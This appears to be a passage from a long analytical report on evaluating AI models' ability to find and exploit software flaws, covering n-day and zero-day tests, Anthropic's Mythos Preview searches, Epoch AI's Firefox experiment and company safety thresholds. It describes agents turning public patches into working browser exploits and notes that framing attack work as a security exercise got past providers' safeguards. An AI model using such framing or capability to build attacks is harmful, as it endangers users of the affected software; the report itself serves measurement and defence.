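The "18 of 21" in press reports refers to crashes (Windows blue screens). There were eight complete exploits. These figures are easy to confuse with the Firefox ones, which are also 18 (patches) and eight (exploits). An attacker who can crash a hospital's Windows machine can interrupt its work, but one with full control can read or change everything on it.

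The eight exploits cost $15,700 in computing, or about $2,000 each, while all 18 crashes together cost about $2,200. With only 21 flaws, the success rate for complete exploits is uncertain (95% Wilson interval: 21% to 59%). That range is too wide to show whether the missing source code made exploitation harder for Mythos Preview, which did about as well on Windows as on Firefox.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those 14, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that the ratings may need to change. Most of this evidence is indirect, because the ratings concern exploitation, not crashes. But Mythos Preview also gained full control through one flaw in the lowest category, which directly contradicts the rating.

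### Fixes that are public but not yet shipped

Epoch AI's experiment is closer to a real attack. Ament and colleagues used GLM 5.3 against each of the six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. They told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached the released version and left it to work alone. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German news report on the experiment, explains that Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements. The model therefore had to work out which changes were security fixes and choose which flaws to use.

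The target was the whole browser, with its defences on. To succeed, GLM 5.3 had to build a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. It did this for all six versions, at about $1,000 each. It had up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12.

The $1,000 is the cost of an attack once the preparation is done. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. They spent a similar amount on Chrome, where GLM 5.3 did not succeed, but they caution that better prompts or a stronger model might.

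In the most recent versions of Firefox, the browser's other protections held until GLM 5.3 combined the first flaw, which had a public fix, with a second, unpublished one. According to KIberblick, the model rediscovered the second flaw by itself in every attempt. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October.

These attacks don't fit neatly into either category. Mozilla had not released a corrected version, so the first flaw was still a zero-day under TrendAI's definition, though not under the VEP charter's. The second flaw was unknown to Mozilla and the public, so it was a zero-day under either definition. The headline result, that a model turned public fixes into exploits, is therefore accurate for the earlier versions but leaves out half of what the model did against the later ones.

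GLM 5.3 came out in August, before any of these versions, so its training data could not have included the fixes. None of the companies running the model for Epoch AI blocked the work. The researchers had presented it as a security exercise, but a real attacker could just as easily present an attack that way.

### Whether n-days are the greater danger

Xiao and colleagues argue that n-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because a patch leads attackers to the flaw. In the past, defenders could usually count on a delay between the patch and the attack. The 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and in a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 n-days. Even a fairly fast system for updating company computers takes about a week to offer a patch to 90% of them. If attackers can develop an exploit in hours, installing patches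 within a week or two no longer gives much protection.

Historical data don't clearly show whether zero-days or n-days do more harm. Most of the exploited flaws that Mandiant counted for 2023 were zero-days, but Mandiant's figure counts flaws rather than attacks, and Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks on a flaw can multiply after disclosure. A flaw that a few careful spies use as a zero-day may be used by thousands of criminals once it is public. However, n-days stop working on any machine that installs the patch. The fixes in Epoch AI's experiment are worse for defenders in this respect, because users had nothing to install.

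One objection to all these tests is that they make agents look more independent than they are. People chose the flaws, prepared the tools and made sure the target was vulnerable. Xiao and colleagues write that a lone operator with no special expertise can now turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon. But in their Firefox test, specialists had built the harness, the exploits took about 12 hours, and ten of the 18 patches yielded no exploit. Xiao and colleagues also note that a real attacker has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

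This objection applies more strongly to some tests than others. ExploitGym's crashing inputs help the agents considerably, although attackers sometimes have them too. For many of the V8 tasks, Wang and colleagues took the input from a test that the developers had published with the patch. In Anthropic's Firefox test, the researchers removed such tests, so the agents had less information than an attacker could have downloaded. An attacker exploiting an n-day has the patch, so giving it to the agent doesn't overstate that threat. Readers would overestimate the agent's ability only if they took the score as evidence that it could have found the flaw by itself.

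The strongest agents may depend less on the supplied flaw than the test designs imply. They captured dozens of ExploitGym's flags through other flaws, and GLM 5.3 found the second Firefox flaw unaided. Cheng and colleagues report another test, SCONE-bench, in which agents must find a flaw in a smart contract (a program that holds and moves cryptocurrency) and use it to steal simulated funds. All 12 flaws in the updated version were used in real attacks reported after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Mythos Preview was the only model to find and exploit all 12 within eight attempts at each. Smart contracts are usually far smaller than browsers, though, so flaws in them are much easier to find.

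On balance, the n-day argument is the better supported of the two as a claim about risk. Three different tests found similar costs: about $1,400 per flaw in ExploitBench, $2,000 per Windows exploit and $1,000 per version of Firefox. A criminal group could afford any of these. Evidence of actual harm is thinner. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, knew of no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. This counts somewhat against the most alarming forecasts, but victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, let alone which model.

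## Tests that search for unreported flaws

Suppose testers had given an agent Tern's code in December 2025, when nobody knew that Tern's image routine contained a mistake. If the agent had reported the mistake, it would have found a zero-day in the strict sense, with no CVE record, patch or exploit to remember or look up. If it had reported nothing, the testers would have learned little, because they couldn't have told whether the agent had missed a flaw or Tern had none.

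Searching current software therefore avoids most of the problem of memorised answers, but leaves testers without known answers to check results against. Anthropic accepted this trade-off when it tested Mythos Preview in early 2026. The model scored close to the maximum on most of the company's existing tests, and Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that a success on a known flaw could have come from memory. When they asked the model to exploit old Linux flaws, it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases.

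Carlini and colleagues define zero-days as flaws that nobody previously knew to exist. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the model the same day, defines them as flaws unknown to the software's developers. Testers can report a flaw and see whether the developers recognise it, but they can't rule out that someone else, such as an intelligence agency, has been using it for years.

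### How Anthropic searched

The researchers put each program and its source code in an isolated environment without internet access. They started Mythos Preview in Claude Code with a prompt of about a paragraph that asked it to find a vulnerability. The agent read the code, ran the program to check for suspected bugs, and finished with either a bug report and a proof of concept or a statement that it had found nothing.

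The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. The researchers then gave each agent a different file, starting with the highest-rated ones, so that the agents wouldn't all find the same flaw. Another copy of the model reviewed each report and filtered out trivial ones. Human contractors checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the developers.

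Anthropic published details of three finds that developers had already fixed.

| Program | Age of flaw | What an attacker could do | Size of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for security | 27 years | Crash a machine remotely | About 1,000 runs, under $20,000 |
| FFmpeg, a library for processing video | 16 years | Crash the program; probably hard to exploit further | Several hundred runs, about $10,000 |
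| FreeBSD, another operating system | 17 years | Take full control of certain file servers without an account | Hundreds of files, several hours |

The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which of the thousand runs would succeed. The $20,000 spent on all the runs also paid for several dozen other finds.

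Only the FreeBSD case includes a complete exploit, which the model built without human help after the first request. Carlini and colleagues call the exploit relatively straightforward, because the usual defences happened not to protect that part of the code. In Linux, the model found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not exploit any of them remotely, even after several thousand scans. It did build nearly a dozen exploits that give someone with an ordinary Linux account full control of the system. In web browsers, the model found and combined flaws by itself, and the researchers then worked with it to make some of the resulting exploits more serious.

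### Which results came from new flaws

Some of the most widely reported numbers from the assessment concern flaws that developers had already patched.

| Result for Mythos Preview | Status of the flaws | What the agent had to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD finds | Unreported | Find the flaw; in FreeBSD, also exploit it |
| Took control of ten programs from the OSS-Fuzz collection | Present in fully patched programs | Find a flaw and gain control through it |
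| 181 working Firefox exploits | Patched | Exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found |
| Exploits for more than half of 40 Linux flaws | Patched, from 2024 and 2025 | Choose promising flaws from a list of 100 and exploit them |

Opus 4.6 had found the Firefox flaws in version 147, and Mozilla fixed them in version 148. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, compared with 181 times for Mythos Preview. The 181 figure counts successful attempts rather than different flaws. The target imitated only part of Firefox and lacked the browser's outer defences. This is strong evidence that Mythos Preview is better at exploiting flaws, but it isn't evidence about how well either model finds them.

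The OSS-Fuzz test measures how well agents both find and exploit flaws. Agents worked from about 7,000 starting points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects, and the researchers graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means full control. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 3 once and never got higher. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* mistakenly reports that they each reached level 5.

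### Searches by other groups

Google used AI to find unreported flaws well before Mythos Preview. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* cites two examples from 2024. Google's Big Sleep agent found memory flaws in the database engine SQLite, and AI-written test programs found others in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic.

In an earlier project, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 on 2,849 recently deployed smart contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws and built exploits worth $3,694 in simulation. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract, so an attacker would barely have made a profit. The $3,476 includes the contracts where GPT-5 found nothing, so it is more informative than the cost of a single successful run.

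OpenAI's newer models have contributed to more serious finds, including the PHP flaw that Calif identified with GPT-5.6 Sol. *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company XBOW used a publicly available OpenAI model to build an attack on Chrome in six days. The attack combined three flaws, which Google has since fixed, and ran code on the underlying Windows machine. The attack is a strict zero-day result only if nobody had reported the flaws when XBOW found them. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment that autumn also produced a previously unknown flaw, although its agents started from public fixes.

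### Why a count of finds is hard to interpret

Two ratios describe how well a search works:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{real flaws reported}}{\text{all reports}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{real flaws reported}}{\text{all flaws present}}$$

Testers can measure precision by checking the reports, but they can't calculate recall because nobody knows how many flaws current software contains. "Thousands of zero-days" could be most of the flaws in the programs that Anthropic searched or a small fraction of them.

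One way to estimate the missing denominator is to search the same software twice. If the searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws, with $m$ in common, a rough estimate of the total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

In CyberGym's open-ended search, GPT-4.1 found 7 new flaws and GPT-5 found 22, with 4 in common. Multiplying 7 by 22 and dividing by 4 gives an estimate of about 39 flaws in total, of which the two models together found 25. But this assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the searches are independent. Two models tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out flaws that neither model could ever find.

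Xint's *You Don't Need Mythos* describes a second search of the programs in Anthropic's announcement. It reports that Xint Code, a scanning product from the security company Theori, found all the main flaws that Anthropic had publicised and twelve others, five of them in OpenBSD's networking code. Anthropic may already have found some of the twelve without publishing them. Xint also knew which programs Anthropic had found flaws in, and it sells the product it tested.

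The number of flaws found also depends heavily on which program is searched. In curl, a tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, as Epoch AI reports. In Firefox, it accounted for 271 of the 423 security flaws that Mozilla fixed in April, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* Other AI tools had already found a dozen or more flaws in curl, which is also much simpler than a browser. The difference between one and 271 is therefore due more to the two programs than to the model.

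Anthropic mostly looked for memory-safety flaws, such as Tern's, in heavily tested software. Carlini and colleagues chose these partly because automatic checkers can confirm them. All 112 such flaws that Opus 4.6 had earlier reported in Firefox were real. A mistake in a program's login rules is harder to confirm, because the program may break its own rules without crashing. Mythos Preview also found mistakes of this kind, but by April there was no patch for any of those Anthropic had reported in web applications.

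Duplicates can inflate the count. One mistake can cause crashes in several places, and agents working on different files may trace different crashes back to it. CyberGym removed such duplicates before counting new flaws. An agent can also find a flaw that someone else has already reported. If an outside researcher reported Tern's flaw on 2 February and an agent found it independently on 5 February, Ternworks would already know about it.

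The model that finds a flaw usually also rates its severity. Anthropic had contractors review 198 of the model's reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the remaining finds include more than a thousand critical flaws if this agreement holds. That is a substantial assumption, because Anthropic sends its most serious reports for human review first, so the 198 may not be typical. The agreement would also be weaker evidence if the contractors saw the model's ratings before choosing their own.

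Outsiders couldn't check most of the finds in April, when developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short strings computed from its unpublished reports and exploits, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had the same document in April. Until a document is released, its hash is no evidence that the flaw is real, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the document could be empty.

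### Planted flaws and known answers

Testers can plant flaws so that they have a known list to score against. In the AI Cyber Challenge, organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, autonomous systems had to find and patch artificial flaws in real open-source software. Theori's system took third place, according to Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents*. Because the organisers know which flaws they planted, they can calculate recall for those flaws. The systems may also find flaws that nobody planted, but recall for those is unknown.

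Planted flaws can help estimate the number of real ones. Suppose testers plant ten flaws in Tern, and an agent finds eight of them along with two real flaws. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the agent has probably found about 80% of both, so Tern has two or three real flaws in total. That assumption is doubtful because planted flaws may be unusually obvious or unlike natural mistakes, as with the transplanted flaws in ZeroDayBench.

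Testers can also use a real flaw that they know about but the models could not have seen in training. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that the company tested whether seven publicly available models could find a critical flaw in V8. At first, the best model ran for 25 hours and used $350 without finding it. A later model found it for $43 in July, and by September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint dates the initial failure to May in one place and to "eight months ago" in another, so the speed of the improvement is uncertain.

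This study covers a single flaw, and Xint sells a service that finds vulnerabilities, so reporting that attacks are getting cheaper helps its sales. The $4.24 is also the cost of a successful search of software that Xint knew contained a critical flaw. An attacker wouldn't know that and would have to pay for unsuccessful searches too, as Anthropic did with OpenBSD. Still, the drop from $350 without a result to $4.24 with one is large enough to suggest real progress on this flaw.

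With a larger set of known flaws, testers can compare models on recall. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested models on finding missing permission checks like Lunary's, which let a user reach somebody else's data. Mythos ranked 15th of 17 configurations on recall, and an older Claude model found 69% more of the flaws than Mythos with the same precision. However, Mythos ran inside a product that looks for many types of flaw, and Semgrep graded Mythos's results with an AI judge but used fixed matching rules for the others. The exact ranking is therefore unreliable, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the model that is best at building exploits is also best at finding every kind of flaw.

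### Finding a flaw and recognising one

Soon after Anthropic's announcement, several groups tested whether cheaper models could find the same flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or inexpensive models only the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw and some background on where the function's data came from. All eight recognised the flaw. One model fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw, and another came close. Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, concludes that the system around a model matters more than the model.

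Fort's models had a much smaller task than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's agents had to work through whole programs, while Fort had already located the faulty function for the models. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that the prompt for the OpenBSD flaw even told the models which comparisons in the code to consider. The test measures whether a model can recognise a flaw in code it is shown. Fort states this limit clearly, though many people who cited the results did not.

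Recognising a flaw is useful only if the model can also recognise sound code. If one file in a 1,000-file program contains a serious flaw, a model that always spots it but also raises a false alarm on 10% of the other files will produce about 101 reports, only one of them real. After a reader raised this problem, Fort gave six of the models the corrected FreeBSD function, three times each. They still reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time.

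clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, tried a more realistic search with two small models on about 50 FreeBSD files. Both searches missed the known flaw at first. One produced 30 reports, of which only one described a real defect, and that was a different bug. When clearbluejar reran this model on the faulty file alone, it found the flaw in all 17 attempts, so the original miss was bad luck. The false alarms were a more persistent problem. An extra step that checked whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw cut the 30 reports to five, but clearbluejar designed that step already knowing the answer.

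AISLE's follow-up is better evidence that cheap models can find new flaws. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple scanner that used OpenAI's smallest model to examine about 35,000 files from the FreeBSD kernel. It flagged hundreds of possible flaws. Fort's team used AI coding assistants to review the top 30 to 40 and found several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's developers confirmed. The computing for this and all the related tests cost less than $100.

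This shows that a small model can find unreported bugs without being told where to look, but not that it would have found the bugs that Anthropic found. Fort measured detection of the known FreeBSD flaw on the file that contains it, so it is unclear whether the flaw would have ranked among the 30 to 40 candidates that the team reviewed. One confirmed bug existed because a fix from 2017 was missing, so a correction may have been public for years. A model's training data may therefore include a fix for the same mistake elsewhere, which makes Carlini and colleagues slightly too confident in saying that a newly discovered zero-day can't have been in that data.

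Other retests disagree even about larger models. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file containing each flaw and tested each model eight times. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, none identified either the FreeBSD or the OpenBSD flaw. Yet Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6 found both and GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw, for less than $30 per file. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a researcher who reproduced Anthropic's finds with commercial models and a specialised workflow. The same model can evidently succeed or fail on the same file depending on its instructions and harness, which supports Fort's view that the system matters.

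The main reply to these retests is that they don't test building exploits, where Mythos Preview advanced most. Semgrep's *Mythos: Bad Takes, Facts, and Fear* argues that finding a flaw after its disclosure means little without a false-positive rate, and that the model improved more at building exploits than at finding flaws. Cheng and colleagues likewise say that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to build complete attacks. Fort asked models to describe how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but not to build a working exploit.

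Epoch AI's review of the public evidence partly supports both sides. It finds that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. That can matter a great deal because people have to check the reports. Epoch AI also knew of no test of finding flaws in source code that still left the best models much room to improve, so the size of any advance is hard to measure.

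### What public records show

Public vulnerability records provide a check independent of Anthropic's own count. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations disclosed 142% more high- and critical-severity flaws in April 2026 than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. Part of the increase may reflect spending, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use of the model through Project Glasswing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also finds that AI is measurably changing how fast people find flaws and which types they find. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* that the flaws AI finds are more likely to let attackers run code remotely.

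*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, from November 2026, estimates the effect of access to Mythos Preview by comparing 13 firms in Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's rules exclude. Before the launch, the average Glasswing firm disclosed 29 flaws a month. Access raised disclosures by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 more flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, as measured by the standard severity score, rose about two and a half times. The increase extended well beyond the memory flaws that Anthropic's own researchers concentrated on, and included flaws that no automatic check can confirm.

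A comparison with 26 large firms outside China gives a smaller increase of about 40%. This comparison ends in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June. The shorter period explains part of the difference, since disclosures rose most from June onwards, but the smaller figure is still a reason to treat 120% as a rough estimate.

Mythos Preview also accounts for only part of the increase in disclosed flaws. Finds credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about four a month per firm to 32, but that is only about a third of the increase. Reports from outside researchers, who had no access to the model, roughly tripled. But public records miss many of the flaws the model found. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, while the study's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month across all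 13 firms.

To examine attacks, the study compares the date a flaw's CVE record appeared, $P$, with the date of the first public evidence of exploitation, $E$. For a follow-up period of $h$ days, set at 30, 60 or 90, the rule is

$$\text{zero-day exploitation: } E \le P, \qquad \text{n-day exploitation: } P < E \le P + h$$

Both of Tern's histories count as n-day exploitation under this rule, even the slower one, in which the attack came before the patch.

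A flaw that nobody attacks is in neither category, so Anthropic's "thousands of zero-days" add nothing to the study's zero-day count unless attackers also used them. Anthropic counts previously unknown flaws that defenders have found, while the study counts flaws that attackers were already using at disclosure.

The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that were exploited as zero-days fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms' share. The share exploited within a month, which was 1.4% before the launch, fell by about two thirds. These estimates are based on few attacks. In the period with a three-month follow-up, attackers exploited 59 of the Glasswing firms' flaws and only eight of the Chinese firms'.

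The study found no significant change in the number of exploited flaws at the Glasswing firms relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. If that number stays constant while total disclosures rise by two thirds, the exploited share falls by 40% even if nobody has prevented an attack. The counts are too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks.

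According to the study's abstract, AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws before attackers exploited them. The data support a narrower claim, that there is no evidence that attackers used the additional flaws before disclosure or in the three months after it. They don't show that attackers would otherwise have found those flaws. If defenders are finding flaws before attackers do, the number of zero-day attacks should eventually fall, but attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-days used between April and September before the launch.

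## Which capability claims each kind of test supports

An agent that breaks into Tern in 2027 might have copied the exploit posted on 20 March, worked from the patch, or found the flaw without help. These routes take very different abilities but produce the same result. The table compares six test designs. In each row, "exploit" means whatever the grader required, so if a crash was enough to pass, the claim covers only crashes.

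| What the agent attacks | Strongest claim a success supports | What a failure shows | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed flaw with a public exploit | It can get an existing attack to work on this target | It struggled with the tools or the target, or the public exploit doesn't work | It may have copied the exploit without understanding it |
| Disclosed flaw with a description | It can build an exploit from a short account of the flaw | It couldn't locate the flaw or couldn't exploit it, and the score doesn't show which | Descriptions vary in detail, and some lead to a public exploit |
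| Disclosed flaw with the patch or a crashing input | It can exploit a flaw that somebody else has located | It couldn't build an exploit within the budget, or the flaw can't be exploited | It may have used a different flaw |
| Disclosed flaw with nothing told | It can find and exploit a flaw in a program that certainly has one | It missed this flaw, though it may have found others | The model may remember the flaw, or the agent may look it up |
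| Transplanted or planted flaw | It can find a flaw that no public record describes in that program | It missed a flaw that was certainly there | Artificial flaws may be unusually easy to spot |
| Unreported flaw in current software | It can find a flaw that developers and earlier testers had missed | Very little, because there may have been nothing to find | Testers choose which programs to search and which finds to publicise |

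Some benchmarks test models on both planted and unknown flaws. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, describes one from the consulting firm Booz Allen that tests whether models can find flaws without source code. The easy part uses a fairly small amount of code with planted flaws. The hard part uses much more code and no planted flaws, so models have to find flaws that Booz Allen doesn't know about. If a model passes only the easy part, it may have struggled with the larger amount of code, or that code may have contained few flaws.

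Recent results suggest that the choice of disclosed flaws can greatly affect scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, meaning that the model exploited every flaw. But noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post that repeats OpenAI's figures, lists only 39.0% for a version of the benchmark labelled "June-August 2026". GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 11.5% between the same two versions. If the label refers to when the flaws became public, memory of the older flaws could explain the lower scores, but so could harder flaws or stronger defences in newer software. GPT-6 Astra's drop may also be larger than it looks, because 39.0% could be the average share of checks passed rather than the share of flaws exploited.

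### One-day scores as a ceiling

Zhu and colleagues called the result of an agent given vulnerability descriptions an upper bound for agents without them. This is sound for one flaw at a time. An agent can ignore a description, so having one should rarely lower its score if the model, tools, budget and grader stay the same and only the intended flaw counts.

The ceiling can fail when any flaw counts. Suppose an agent with the description exploits Tern's image flaw in 30% of attempts. Without a description, it has only a 10% chance of finding and exploiting any particular flaw, but Tern contains five. If the chances are independent, the probability that it exploits at least one is

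$$1-(1-0.1)^5 \approx 41\%$$

A one-day score is a reasonable ceiling on how often an agent would find and exploit the same flaws unaided, but not on how often it could break into the same programs. On CVE-Bench, for example, AutoGPT scored better without vulnerability descriptions than with them.

The ceiling from one benchmark also doesn't apply to another. Some of the vulnerabilities in ExploitGym may be impossible to exploit, so a model could score poorly there and still do well in a search where it chooses which vulnerabilities to exploit.

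### Success without hints

An agent that exploits a disclosed flaw without hints has shown that it can find new flaws only if it neither remembered the flaw nor looked it up. But even a clean test makes searching look more productive than it is, because every program in it contains a flaw that somebody has already found. Suppose an agent finds the flaw in 40% of the test programs, which is one find for every 2.5 programs it searches. If only one in 50 programs outside the test has a comparable flaw, its chance of success with each program is

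$$0.4 \times 0.02 = 0.8\%$$

The agent would have to search 125 programs on average for each find, at 50 times the cost, and people would also have to check its false alarms.

The strongest current models can clearly find new flaws, but the evidence for this comes from the unreported flaws they have found. OpenAI's tests of Astra produced an example by accident. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was concerned about contamination in public benchmarks, so it built an internal test from recently disclosed, high-severity flaws. During this test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Those two finds are better evidence that Astra can discover flaws than its successes on the disclosed ones.

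### What one new flaw shows

A single confirmed find is enough to refute the claim that a model cannot find new flaws. It reveals little about how often the model succeeds. In Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, one run out of about 1,000 found the 27-year-old flaw. If each run has a chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $r$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^r$$

If $p$ is one in 1,000, an attacker would need about 700 runs for an even chance of finding that flaw. This would cost about $14,000 at Anthropic's average of roughly $20 a run. So a model can be dangerous even with a very low success rate, if the attacker can afford to keep trying and can tell real finds from false alarms.

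A model can also find several zero-days and still fail most of the challenges it is given. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests on a set of challenges called FrontierCyber. Astra found and exploited multiple zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some of them in widely used software and mobile devices. Yet most of the Medium and Hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the Elite category.

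Finding a new flaw is stronger evidence of a model's general ability when testers choose the programs in advance and report every search, and when the model succeeds in several kinds of software. Anthropic's results in curl and Firefox were very different, which shows why testing one program isn't enough.

### Low scores and safety

A low score may reflect the test conditions more than the model's ability. For example, OpenAI's filters stopped GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, and a small budget limited Claude Opus 4.6 on CyberGym-E2E. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that others may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing them.

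Small tests can also miss a real ability. If a model fails on all $n$ tasks, and the tasks are independent and typical of what the testers care about, the highest success rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

Claude Opus 4.8 did not gain full control through any of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's n-day study, but its true success rate on similar flaws could still be as high as 13%.

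A low score is good evidence of safety only if testers turned the filters off, gave the agent strong tools and a budget at least as large as a likely attacker's, and used tasks easier than a real attack. A model that can't exploit a flaw when it has the patch and a crashing input, and the defences are off, probably can't exploit it in a real system either. This conclusion applies only to the harnesses available at the time, and people may build better ones later.

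A low score with filters on measures how well the safeguards work rather than what the model can do. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cyber work, while vetted security professionals can apply for three levels of fuller access. A test of the public version would therefore underestimate what those professionals can do with the model, or what an attacker could do after bypassing the safeguards.

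### Zero-days in company safety policies

The largest AI companies publish policies that tie safeguards to what their models can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical rating also requires safeguards during development.

According to a December 2025 post by OpenAI, a model can reach the High rating for cybersecurity by either developing "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" or meaningfully assisting with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial facilities. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can identify flaws and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches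 Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

These conditions don't specify who must be unaware of a zero-day. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the ability as finding "previously unknown security flaws" when the company rated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026. This excludes public but unpatched flaws, which TrendAI would call zero-days, and the public flaws in the "zero-day" settings of CVE-Bench and the 2024 study.

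OpenAI's High condition is looser than its Critical one because it mentions developing exploits but not identifying flaws. Testers could arguably check the High condition by giving a model an unreported flaw and asking for an exploit. For Critical, the model must also find the flaws, so the right evidence is working exploits from its own search of many current, fully defended systems. A perfect score on ExploitBench supports only the exploit-building part of a Critical rating. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many", so the rating depends partly on judgement.

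On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it paused internal work with the model where that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework soon afterwards.

Google's framework bases its cyber threshold on harm, without using the term "zero-day". A model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. None of the six test designs measures this directly. The closest test would compare the damage similar groups of attackers can do in a simulation with and without the model. Exploit tests can still serve as warnings, because Google examines a model more closely once it reaches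 one of its "alert thresholds", which may draw on test results and expert opinion.

Under the same framework, Google may conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if a similarly capable one is already publicly available with few safeguards. The critique *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that the policy relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. That criticism matters more for a threshold based on expected harm than for one based on working exploits, because outsiders can at least count exploits.

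The table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It doesn't cover cyberattacks, so no score on a zero-day test crosses a threshold in that table. Anthropic instead limits cyber misuse through its filters and access programmes. Its policy page, updated on 2 December, lists this July version of the policy as the current one.

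| Threshold | Is "zero-day" in the wording? | Test that would provide evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Yes, in one of two conditions | Remote exploits for unreported flaws in well-defended software, or a simulated intrusion into a company |
| OpenAI, Critical | Yes, in one of two conditions | Unaided searches of many hardened systems that end in working exploits, or a complete attack from a high-level goal |
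| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | No | A comparison of attackers with and without the model |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in the table | None |

### The UK institute's cyber range

OpenAI's conditions about intrusions and complete attacks require tests that cover more than the exploitation of a single flaw. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses simulated networks for practising attacks, called cyber ranges. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK’s Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn’t Survive Its First Round* on 2 December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models had beaten the hardest range AISI had built.

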